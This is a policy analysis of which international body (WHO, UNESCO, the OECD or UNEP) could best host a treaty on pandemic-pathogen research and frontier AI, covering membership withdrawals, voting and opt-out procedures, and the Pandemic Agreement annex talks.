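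WHO has not accepted the American withdrawal. Its founders included no general exit clause and provided only for a member that found a later amendment to the constitution unacceptable. When the United States joined in 1948, it obtained a special right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current financial year. It gave the notice but did not pay its dues for 2024 and 2025. For that reason, WHO does not regard the departure as legally binding, according to *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). A footnote to WHO's list of members states that its governing bodies have yet to consider the American notice. Health Policy Watch reported that in May 2026 the Assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, a penalty that makes sense only if the United States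 is still a member.

In practice, the United States has left WHO. KFF reports that it has recalled its staff, stopped its funding and ended all official participation in running the agency. The United States also denies having any obligations under the Pandemic Agreement or the International Health Regulations, WHO's rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. Anyone planning treaty talks at WHO today would have to assume that American delegates will not attend.

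The American position could change before a treaty was ready. Trump began withdrawing the United States from WHO in 2020, and President Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. The mercury treaty took more than two presidential terms to come into force. The American position when talks open is therefore a poor guide to its position at ratification, and negotiators would have some reason to leave room for the United States to join later if it is absent at first.

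### The United States and UNESCO

The US departure from UNESCO is legally simpler because UNESCO's constitution has an exit clause, which Daily Mirror's *United States withdraws from UNESCO* identifies as Article II(6). A withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the member gives notice. The United States gave notice on 22 July 2025, and its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to the State Department's statement as reported by TASS. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) gives the same timing. The United States is therefore still a member in early December 2026.

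The United States will leave UNESCO for a third time. The State Department accused the organization of a "globalist, ideological agenda" and objected to its admission of Palestine in 2011. The United States first left at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003, then left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023.

### The memorandum of January 2026

Trump went much further on 7 January 2026. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), orders American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. Several matter to treaty-making, including the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the General Assembly whose drafts often become treaties, and the UN climate convention, which is itself a treaty. The list also includes the Intergovernmental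 Panel on Climate Change, the UN Register of Conventional Arms and IUCN, the conservation union that Wilson and Baum proposed as a model for a new body. UNEP and the OECD are not on the list.

"Withdrawal" means different things for different bodies. For UN entities, the memorandum defines it as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The United States could hardly do more with the International Law Commission, because its members are individuals, not states. Leaving the climate convention requires formal notice and then a year's wait, so the memorandum alone could not end American membership.

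The United States could yet leave UNEP or the OECD. According to the memorandum, Trump is still reviewing the Secretary of State's findings. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported a further withdrawal in September 2026, from a body that was not on the January list. Even so, the omission of UNEP and the OECD from that list is some evidence that Washington still sees a use for both. Similarly, the United States is leaving four of the UN's five regional commissions but staying in the one for Europe (IISD, 2026).

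### Argentina, Nicaragua and Israel

Argentina gave notice to leave WHO on 17 March 2025. *Argentina has officially left the World Health Organization* (Salido, 2026) reported that the government declared the withdrawal complete a year later, citing "health sovereignty". Unlike the United States, Argentina had never reserved a right to leave. According to *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (Think Global Health, 2026), Argentina relied instead on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some circumstances lets a state leave a treaty that has no exit clause. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised in January 2026 that the notice "should not be accepted as effective".

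The World Health Assembly avoided ruling on Argentina's departure from WHO. In May 2026, Paraguay asked it to recognise the departure, and a group led by Norway resisted. The members agreed to take note of Argentina's message, welcome its cooperation and declare no further action desirable "at this stage", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. WHO treated seven Soviet-bloc states much the same way when they tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. It classed them as inactive, and they later resumed membership without reapplying. Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's legal counsel, told Sassmannshausen that the UN would probably keep listing both Argentina and the United States as members.

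This makes it easy for a government to return, but leaves its duties unclear in the meantime. Early in 2026, a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port reported several cases of hantavirus, a virus people usually catch from rodents. Think Global Health notes that it was unclear whether Argentina had to report the cases through WHO or through the Pan American Health Organization, the older regional body to which it still belongs. If the virus had been engineered, such confusion could have delayed the response by days.

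Nicaragua is leaving UNESCO because the agency gave a press freedom prize to La Prensa, a Nicaraguan newspaper whose staff work in exile. Nicaragua's membership also ends on 31 December 2026, according to The Tico Times' *Nicaragua to Leave UNESCO After Press Freedom Prize Awarded to La Prensa* (2025). Unless other countries join or leave, UNESCO will begin 2027 with 192 members. Israel left UNESCO at the end of 2018 but is still in WHO. Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw* reports that Israel warned other WHO members that more countries might follow the United States, or lose interest without formally leaving.

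These governments can still vote in the UN itself. In October 2026, 153 states at the UN voted for a non-binding declaration on pandemics, and The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026) names the three that voted against it as the United States, Israel and Argentina. Moving treaty talks from WHO to the General Assembly would let the absent states take part again, but it would not make them more willing to agree.

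### Joining a treaty without belonging to its host

A treaty's clauses determine who may join it, and they often admit states that don't belong to the host body. WHO's tobacco treaty is open to any UN member, even one outside WHO. UNESCO's General Conference can invite non-members to join the World Heritage Convention. Russia has never been an OECD member but has been a party to the OECD's convention against bribery since 2012. China and India, also non-members, have joined a convention on tax cooperation that the OECD drew up with the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. The OECD can therefore produce a treaty with wide participation despite its small membership.

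A state that leaves the host body may still have duties under the treaty. UNESCO told Divergentes (*UNESCO warns*) that Nicaragua's withdrawal from the organization did not release the country from its obligations to protect its World Heritage sites.

States that belong to a host body often decline to join its treaties. The United States has belonged to UNEP from the beginning but never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, which came out of talks UNEP convened, or the convention's Cartagena Protocol on the safe handling of modified organisms. Wilson considered this a major limitation, because the country has some of the most advanced and potentially dangerous bioengineering. The United States also signed WHO's tobacco treaty in 2004 but has not ratified it. When WHO's members voted on the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, 124 supported it and 11, including Russia, Italy and Iran,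 abstained, according to KFF.

The host's membership still matters. WHO's opt-out regulations apply automatically only to its members, so an organisation with gaps in its membership would benefit less from that method. Governments also resent being asked to sign rules that others wrote. For years, the OECD led negotiations on international tax and invited many non-members to take part, but African governments still considered the arrangement unfair. In November 2023, a committee of the General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to start work on a UN tax convention, against the wishes of most OECD members. An AI treaty from the OECD could provoke a similar reaction, particularly if it restricted technology that poorer countries did not yet have.

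### Whether a treaty needs every state

Wilson and Baum took it for granted that a treaty on catastrophic risks should be global. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An accident or deliberate misuse in one country could harm all the others.
2. It could happen in any country.
3. If some countries restrict dangerous work, people will move it to countries that do not.
4. Once the harm has begun to spread, a country cannot reliably protect itself alone.

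If all four are true, any state left outside the treaty exposes everyone else.

Wilson argued that the release of one dangerous engineered organism could cause catastrophe in most or all other states, and COVID-19 has since shown how quickly a contagious virus can spread. But cross-border harm does not prove that every state must join a treaty. A nuclear war, for example, would also harm countries without nuclear weapons, but those countries could not prevent one by signing a treaty.

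The argument depends much more on whether the danger could begin anywhere, as Wilson and Baum assumed. Wilson had some evidence for this in biology. By 2012, people could order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars and buy the machines that make it on eBay, and high-school students were entering synthetic biology competitions. The tools were spreading, but this does not show that an amateur in any country could produce a pandemic virus. The ferret experiments of 2011 took place in specialised laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States. Still, a treaty should last for decades, and work that needs an elite laboratory when negotiations start may not need one by the time the treaty enters into force.

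There is less evidence that dangerous work would move to countries outside a treaty. Wilson counted 165 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and warned that people could work in the remaining countries. The convention now has more than 185 parties, so fewer countries remain outside it. Moving is also difficult. A virologist needs a secure laboratory, trained colleagues, funding and journals willing to publish the results, and an AI company needs chips, electricity and customers. Relocation is most plausible for work that is very profitable or that its sponsors want to hide.

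A treaty can do a great deal of good without every state joining, but its value depends heavily on what happens in the states outside it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten states carried out 90% of the world's risky experiments, and a treaty among them stopped all of these. If none of the experiments moved to other states, the danger would fall by 90%. If a third of them moved, it would fall by 60%. If the experiments that moved also became twice as likely to cause an accident, because the new laboratories were worse, it would fall by only 30%.

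Seeking universal participation can also weaken a treaty, and a strict treaty among thirty states could easily prevent more harm than a vague one among 190. Wilson observed that the Cartagena Protocol lets each country decide which risks are acceptable, and that countries differ widely. Genetically modified crops, for example, were popular in the United States, Argentina and Canada but met resistance in Europe and Japan. Negotiators who want every government to sign will be tempted to allow the same discretion, but Wilson thought that catastrophic risks required uniform rules.

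### Starting with a few states

Supporters of small-group treaties reply that when few states have a dangerous capability, those states can make the rules themselves. In 1963, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then invited other states to join. The three had carried out nearly all the tests up to then, so the ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout. However, France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

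The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dealt with outsiders better. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join, which made staying out costly, and every UN member eventually joined. A treaty on new technologies could likewise require both a minimum number of parties and a minimum share of the dangerous activity before it enters into force, and its parties could refuse to supply outsiders with critical equipment.

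A treaty among a few states suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, better than it suits pathogens. The companies that train these models are mostly in the United States and China, and they rely on advanced chips made largely in Taiwan with machines from a single Dutch company. Most countries cannot currently train a frontier model, so the danger could not begin just anywhere, at least in training. Such a treaty could therefore cover most of the activity, and members that control the supply of chips could make it hard for developers to move to countries outside it. But it would achieve little without both the United States and China.

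A small group of states would find it harder to control how people use AI after training. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Training a model of a given ability also tends to become cheaper as methods improve. A small-group treaty on AI would probably need to admit more states over time, so it would be sensible to include a procedure for admitting them in the original text.

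With pathogens, wide participation is useful from the start. Many countries have laboratories that can modify viruses, and the equipment is harder to track than large stocks of specialised chips. An infected traveller might also fall ill far from the source, so the first patients could appear anywhere, and other countries would need a prompt report from wherever that happened. A few advanced states could agree among themselves on rules for experiments, but they could not create a worldwide warning system. KFF reports that the United States has been exploring bilateral agreements to obtain information on outbreaks. The United States would need such agreements with almost every country to match the coverage of a universal system.

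The importance of wide membership depends on the treaty. For outbreak reporting, WHO's near-universal membership is an advantage, although the absence of the United States matters far more than one missing member out of 194 suggests. For an AI treaty among a few powers, having the right states matters much more than having many. The OECD includes the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all important in making AI systems or chips, but it lacks China. Taiwan belongs to none of the four bodies. UNEP is the only one in which the United States, China, Russia and India all have undisputed and continuing membership, but its mandate is probably the least suited to AI.

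## Treaty-making power: how a text is adopted and becomes binding

The four bodies differ in what their members can adopt by vote. WHO and UNESCO can adopt treaties for states to ratify. WHO can also adopt regulations that bind members without ratification unless they opt out. The OECD can take decisions that bind its members, but a single member can block them. UNEP can start treaty negotiations but cannot adopt the treaty itself.

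Suppose that governments wanted every state to license its high-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous microbes behind barriers such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and to report any accident in which a microbe might have escaped. All four bodies could use the same wording, but under their different procedures, the votes it needed, the states it bound and the time it took would differ.

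### Conventions at WHO

Article 19 of WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt a convention on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote. Only votes for and against count, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. If all 194 states on WHO's list voted for or against the laboratory duty, it would need 130 votes in favour. If only 150 did, it would need 100. The Pandemic Agreement received 124 votes in favour and none against, so it needed 83.

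Each member would still have to accept the convention through its own constitutional process, but Article 20 requires every member, including any that voted no, to "take action" on acceptance within 18 months of adoption and tell the Director-General what it has done. A member that has not accepted the convention by then must give its reasons.

The phrase is vague, though, and a government could probably satisfy it by sending the text to its parliament. Article 20 also sets no penalty for missing the deadline. It could require countries with many high-containment laboratories to explain why they had not accepted a licensing rule, but not to accept it.

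Article 23 lets the Assembly make recommendations by simple majority on any matter within WHO's competence, but members have no legal duty to follow them.

### Opt-out regulations

Article 21 gives the Assembly a much stronger power, but only over five subjects:

- (a) sanitary and quarantine requirements, and other procedures to stop disease spreading between countries;
- (b) the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices;
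- (c) standards for diagnostic procedures;
- (d) the safety, purity and potency of biological and pharmaceutical products in international trade;
- (e) the advertising and labelling of those products.

WHO can adopt regulations by a simple majority because its constitution does not list them among the questions that require two thirds. Under Article 22, a regulation comes into force for all members after due notice, except for those that reject it or enter a reservation in time. A reservation is a statement by which a state accepts a text but excludes or changes part of it for itself.

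If 150 members voted yes or no, 76 could therefore pass a laboratory regulation, while a convention would need 100. What happens after the vote matters more, because a government has to act to join a convention, whereas a regulation binds it unless it opts out. A government that is busy, divided or mildly opposed will therefore usually end up bound by a regulation but not by a convention.

The main example is the International Health Regulations. They began in 1951 as the International Sanitary Regulations, which combined older quarantine conventions. The Assembly renamed them in 1969 and rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Their parties now number 197, made up of the 194 members WHO lists plus the Holy See, Liechtenstein and Palestine.

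### The 2024 amendments

The latest changes to the Regulations show how opting out works. In January 2022, the United States proposed a broad package of amendments in response to COVID-19. That May, the Assembly could agree only to speed up future amendments, cutting the period for rejecting them from 18 months to 10 and the wait before they took effect from 24 months to 12. It also opened a wider negotiation, in which governments submitted more than 300 proposals.

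The Assembly adopted a much smaller set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The Director-General notified governments on 19 September 2024, which started the ten-month period for objections. According to a government statement published by UK Parliament, Britain had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations, and it accepted them all. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

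Eleven states rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly the belief that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. The other seven needed their parliaments' approval first. In Germany, for example, the constitution requires ratifying legislation, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

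A cautious government has good reason to reject amendments first and decide later. It can withdraw a rejection at any time, but a rejection that arrives after the deadline has no effect, and the Regulations contain no exit clause for WHO members. Germany seems to have done this. In a count made after Palestine joined in December 2025, *Update from the World Health Organization* shows the amendments in force for 184 of the 197 parties, and Germany is no longer among the exceptions.

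Of the 13 others, nine had rejected the 2024 amendments. The remaining four, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected the faster timetable of 2022, so the old one still applied to them. The Netherlands had also rejected the 2024 amendments. For the other three, the amendments were due to take effect on 19 September 2026 unless they rejected them within 18 months.

An opt-out procedure can also bind a country before its parliament has finished examining the text. In Australia, the parliamentary review lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for an election. The Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* records that the review restarted on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for rejection. The committee held its public hearing on 23 October, a month after the amendments came into force. It received 307 submissions, including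 four bulk campaigns that together brought in more than 14,000. Shortening the deadline probably made the Regulations quicker to update but led to more rejections and some public resentment. A laboratory regulation would need national legislation in many countries, so the old 18-month deadline might suit it better.

Rejections also leave states under different versions of the same text. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, some parties would not recognize that level of alert. Such gaps would matter more for laboratories, because a rule on dangerous research achieves little if the countries that do the research reject it. The Netherlands and the United States, which hosted the bird flu experiments of 2011, were among the eleven.

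A state that objected to only part of a laboratory regulation, such as its application to military sites, could try a reservation instead. Under the current rules for amendments, the other parties would have three months to object. If at least a third of them (about 66 states) did so and the state refused to withdraw its reservation, the matter would go to the Assembly, which could reject the reservation by majority vote if it conflicted with the purpose of the Regulations. Military exemptions have already caused one dispute, when Iran objected to a US reservation to the 2005 Regulations. Iran argued that the reservation would exempt US forces and that most WHO members had rejected the same exemption during the negotiations.

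### Whether Article 21(a) covers laboratories

WHO could use this route only if the laboratory duty fitted one of the five subjects. The best candidate is Article 21(a), which covers "other procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease".

A duty to report accidents that might cause an outbreak would be a modest extension of the Regulations. They define disease "irrespective of origin or source" and already require states to tell WHO about unusual events that could become international emergencies.

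Licensing is harder to fit in. Its supporters could argue that keeping a virus inside a laboratory is a way to prevent its international spread. They could add that the Regulations already apply beyond ports and borders. Since 2005, states have had to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks throughout their territory, and the 2024 amendments added prevention to this duty.

Opponents could reply that "other procedures" comes after sanitary and quarantine requirements, and that lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. Quarantine applies to people and goods that may already carry a disease, whereas a licence determines who may do certain research, perhaps years before anyone is at risk. Opponents could also cite *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024), which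 lists the lack of "deep prevention", meaning action to stop outbreaks from starting, among the main shortcomings of the 2005 version. But this criticism concerns what governments chose to put in the Regulations, and Article 21 may allow more than that.

The supporters probably have the better legal case if the regulation covers only laboratories holding microbes that could spread from person to person. Anthrax rarely does, and crop diseases do not infect people, so licensing laboratories for holding them would be much harder to justify. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion does not rule out the regulation, as long as it deals with safety and not weapons.

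The political case for using Article 21(a) is weaker. Seven governments needed parliamentary approval even for the fairly modest changes of 2024, and licensing would require far more new law. The Regulations give a state up to 12 extra months to adjust its laws if it asks in time, but many governments might find it simpler to reject the whole amendment. WHO's members could reduce this risk by putting the duty to report accidents into the Regulations and licensing into a separate convention. If the Assembly opened negotiations in May 2027 and they moved at the pace of the last round, the reporting duty would come into force in about September 2030.

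### Conventions and recommendations at UNESCO

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can adopt both conventions and recommendations. Article IV(4) of UNESCO's constitution requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for a convention, but only a simple majority of them for a recommendation. If all 192 members expected in 2027 voted, the laboratory duty would need 128 votes as a convention and 97 as a recommendation. Members with large arrears lose their vote unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond their control.

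Members must submit both kinds of text to their "competent authorities" within a year of the end of the session, and the Conference receives reports on what they did next. In most countries, the competent authority for a licensing rule would be the parliament or a ministry. A government that had voted against the rule would still have to put it before that authority, which might give domestic supporters a chance to argue for it. But the government would not have to recommend or ratify the text.

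UNESCO's procedure is slow because its General Conference normally meets every two years, and usually one session commissions a text and a later one adopts it. The recommendation on AI ethics took from November 2019 to November 2021. If the late 2027 session commissioned a laboratory convention, the next ordinary session could adopt it in late 2029, and governments would then have until late 2030 to submit it to their national authorities. A third of the members can demand an extraordinary session, but they would still need a finished text to vote on.

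### Decisions at the OECD

Article 5 of the OECD's founding convention allows the organisation to take decisions, make recommendations, and enter into agreements with its members, other states and international organisations. A decision binds all members unless it states otherwise, while recommendations are not binding. The OECD counts around 460 substantive legal instruments produced by its members since 1961, including declarations and international agreements as well as decisions and recommendations.

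Under Article 6, decisions and recommendations both need the agreement of all members, each of which has one vote. A member can abstain without blocking a proposal, and the decision then applies only to the other members. If 33 of the 38 members supported the laboratory duty and five abstained, it would apply to the 33, but a single no vote would stop it from applying to anyone. Members can agree unanimously to use a different voting rule in special cases, but a country that wanted to block a decision would be unlikely to give up its veto.

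Abstaining at the OECD resembles opting out at WHO, but an OECD member must decide when the council votes, while a WHO member has months to consult its parliament. However, an OECD decision does not bind a member until that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. In practice, an OECD decision on laboratories might wait for parliaments almost as long as a treaty would.

The OECD has experience with binding rules that involve laboratories. Since 1981, a council decision has required members to accept one another's chemical safety data if the tests followed agreed methods and standards of laboratory practice. A decision on dangerous microbes would be more intrusive. To also cover China, India and Russia, OECD members would need a separate treaty open to non-members.

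### Negotiations convened by UNEP

UNEP has none of these powers. The UN Environment Assembly can pass resolutions, which do not bind states, and can open treaty talks by a simple majority. If all 193 members voted, 97 could start talks on the laboratory duty. A separate diplomatic conference would then adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, unless two thirds voted to use a different rule.

If talks began at the end of 2027 and the process took as long as it did for the mercury treaty, the new treaty would enter into force around the middle of 2036.

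The table compares the main routes for the laboratory duty. For the diplomatic conference, it assumes that all 193 UN members take part.

| Route | Votes needed if every state votes | Votes needed if 150 vote yes or no | States it would bind | When it would bind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO convention | 130 of 194 | 100 | Those that ratify | Once the treaty's own conditions are met |
| WHO regulation | 98 of 194 | 76 | Every member that does not reject it | 12 months after notice, if it amends the existing Regulations |
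| UNESCO convention | 128 of 192 | 100 | Those that ratify | Once the treaty's own conditions are met |
| UNESCO recommendation | 97 of 192 | 76 | None | Never |
| OECD decision | All 38, not counting abstentions | Does not apply | Members that vote for it | After each member's constitutional procedures |
| Conference after UNEP talks | 129 of 193 | 100 | Those that ratify | Once the treaty's own conditions are met |

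### Voting and consensus

Governments use these majorities less often than the rules suggest. At WHO, UNESCO and UNEP they usually seek consensus, which means adopting a text without a vote because no state formally objects, though some can still dislike parts of it. Consensus makes sense for treaties because a vote cannot force outvoted states to ratify, and those may be the states whose laboratories caused the concern.

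The disadvantage is that a few states can hold up everyone else. The plastics talks that UNEP convened, for instance, closed without an agreed text in December 2024 and again in August 2025. A state may block a treaty, even though it could decline to join, because the treaty could still affect it, for example if the parties refuse to trade with outsiders or if the treaty's standards become the norm for international research. Some states may also block a text to obtain money or technology in return for their consent.

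Voting may be becoming more common. *Reclaiming 'Health Sovereignty'* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that Ilona Kickbusch, who founded the Global Health Centre at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, warned in October 2026 that states increasingly split and vote instead of seeking consensus, citing recent votes in the UN General Assembly. Later that month, the General Assembly adopted its declaration on pandemics with three votes against, amid disputes over sharing and access to vaccines, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). If the Assembly had insisted on consensus, any one of the three opponents could have blocked the declaration. However, it was not binding, so losing the vote had little effect on them.

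The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is a better guide to what voting can achieve when the text is binding. India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force without India's ratification, and India has never signed it. Most of the world's states have ratified, so the treaty would have taken effect long ago if it had required only a fixed number of ratifications from any states. If supporters of a laboratory treaty expected to adopt it over objections, they would need to write in that kind of numerical threshold.

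Consensus can also conceal disagreement. No state blocked the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, yet eleven had rejected them by the following July. The right to opt out may have made consensus easier, because a government with doubts could let the text pass without accepting it. The OECD's abstention rule gives members a similar choice, but only at the time of the vote.

Negotiators on the laboratory duty could aim for consensus and vote only if that fails. If delegates know that 100 votes out of 150 will adopt a text, one objector has less power to weaken it. The WHO and UNESCO constitutions already provide for that vote. In talks convened by UNEP, governments would be wise to settle the voting rule first, because once a dispute over substance begins, the states in the minority have a strong reason to oppose voting.

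## Treaty record: what each body has and has not concluded

Legal powers matter only if governments use them, so the table lists the main binding instruments that governments have concluded through each body. "Mandate" is the year governments formally decided to negotiate. Some numbers of parties are approximate because states are still joining.

| Body | Instrument | Subject | Mandate | Adopted | In force | Parties |
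|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | International Health Regulations, current version | Reporting and handling outbreaks | 1995 | 2005 | 2007 | 197 |
| WHO | Framework Convention on Tobacco Control | Tobacco use | 1999 | 2003 | 2005 | 183 |
| WHO | Pandemic Agreement | Preventing and responding to pandemics | 2021 | 2025 | Not yet | None |
| UNEP | Vienna Convention | Ozone research and cooperation | 1981 | 1985 | 1988 | 198 |
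| UNEP | Montreal Protocol | Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 198 |
| UNEP | Basel Convention | Hazardous waste shipments | 1987 | 1989 | 1992 | About 190 |
| UNEP | Convention on Biological Diversity | Species and ecosystems | 1989 | 1992 | 1993 | 196 |
| UNEP | Stockholm Convention | Long-lasting toxic chemicals | 1997 | 2001 | 2004 | About 185 |
| UNEP | Minamata Convention | Mercury | 2009 | 2013 | 2017 | About 150 |
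| UNESCO | World Heritage Convention | Cultural and natural sites | 1970 | 1972 | 1975 | 196 |
| UNESCO | Intangible heritage convention | Living traditions | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | About 185 |
| UNESCO | Anti-doping convention | Drugs in sport | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | About 190 |
| UNESCO | Cultural expressions convention | Films, music, books and other arts | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | About 160 |
| OECD | Decision on mutual acceptance of data | Chemical safety tests | Late 1970s | 1981 | 1981 | 38 members and at least 7 others |
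| OECD | Anti-Bribery Convention | Bribery of foreign officials | 1997 | 1997 | 1999 | About 45 |

UNEP convened or prepared the talks on the six treaties listed under its name. Governments agreed on most of the treaties in the table two to four years after deciding to negotiate. The table leaves out failed talks, so it makes each body look more reliable than it is.

WHO has done more than Wilson and Baum credited it with. They wrote in 2013 that it had concluded only one treaty, which was true only of Article 19 conventions, which states must ratify. WHO's opt-out regulations on disease control had bound most of its members since 1952, and other regulations covered the naming of diseases and causes of death. The parties to the tobacco convention had also adopted a protocol against cigarette smuggling in November 2012, three months before Wilson and Baum published. The protocol took effect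 in 2018.

### Tobacco

The World Health Assembly set up a body to negotiate the tobacco convention in 1999. Delegates held six rounds of talks between October 2000 and early 2003, and the Assembly adopted the text unanimously in May 2003. The convention took effect in February 2005, after 40 ratifications. Parties must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of cigarette packs, protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places, and ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow.

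WHO's members can therefore agree on rules that hurt a rich industry. The convention is weaker evidence that they could agree on rules for dangerous technologies, because a country that reduces smoking gets healthier citizens whatever its neighbours do. A country that restricts risky virus research bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. Its government may also worry that rivals will continue the research.

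### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Assembly held a special session and set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty. Governments meant to finish by May 2024 but took another year. The full Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 20 May 2025, the day after a committee vote, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*.

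The agreement covers the whole course of a pandemic, from prevention to the distribution of vaccines. Under the text that WHO (2025) published with the Assembly's resolution, each party must:

- draw up plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, which must cover the spread of disease from animals to people and the safety and security of laboratories;
- strengthen its health system and protect its health workers;
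- speed up the approval of vaccines and medicines in an emergency;
- adopt policies on the conditions it attaches to publicly funded research.

Most of these duties are qualified. The planning duty, for example, applies in accordance with national law and "subject to the availability of resources", so a government that did little could usually find an excuse in the text. The parties' regular meeting can adopt non-binding guidelines on prevention. Duties to share technology apply only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. During a pandemic, a party must "consider" setting aside for poorer countries some of the vaccines it buys, but it does not have to do so.

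IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* notes that the agreement gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. Fears that it would grant these powers played a large part in public opposition to the agreement.

The most demanding provision, Article 12, creates a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO (treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

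In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its output of vaccines, medicines and tests for the disease. According to "The World and Japan" Database, manufacturers must donate at least half of that share, and WHO would buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

### Why no state can sign it yet

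Article 12 only outlines this system and leaves the details to an annex. Under Article 31, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted that annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The Assembly has urged governments to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic begins before then.

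The annex was due in May 2026. On 1 May, the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and later that month the Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027. The ninth formal round, in November 2026, brought progress but no agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that further rounds would follow in January, February and March.

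Governments disagree most about when a company or laboratory should take on binding obligations. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mainly African and other developing countries, proposed standard contracts that users would have to accept before receiving a pathogen or its sequence. South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, wants such contracts to be the system's "legal backbone". The European Union and other industrialised countries reply that contracts covering every user from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and tempt people to obtain pathogens elsewhere. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the Assembly's extension explicitly requires the negotiators to develop binding contracts, which makes a purely voluntary system less likely.

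They also disagree about who should hold the samples and data. Under the African proposal, countries would keep their own and give access through national or regional institutions. The EU proposal would link existing laboratories and databases through common rules. Both proposals include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample. These shared elements do not settle how much control a country would keep after it shares a pathogen.

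Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens to include. They have moved towards combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), most developed countries want the definition to "include" these two groups, while many developing countries want it to be "comprised of" them, which would rule out anything else. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours the developing countries' position, but his account of the draft wording is detailed.

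Many developed countries also want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate threat to people. Some developing countries refuse to share pathogens early unless they receive benefits early, during smaller outbreaks as well as pandemics.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, thinks the whole exchange rests on weak leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that a manufacturer can often obtain a pathogen from another source, and that tracing the use of a particular sequence may be impractical. He would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of pandemic products, since a company cannot easily avoid the regulator in a country where it wants to sell. Pakistan's delegate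 answered a similar objection in November, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (quoted in Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

Love is probably right that regulators have more power over a company than a laboratory in another country does. But his approach would only work if governments with large pharmaceutical markets imposed the conditions, and some of those governments are now resisting binding contracts.

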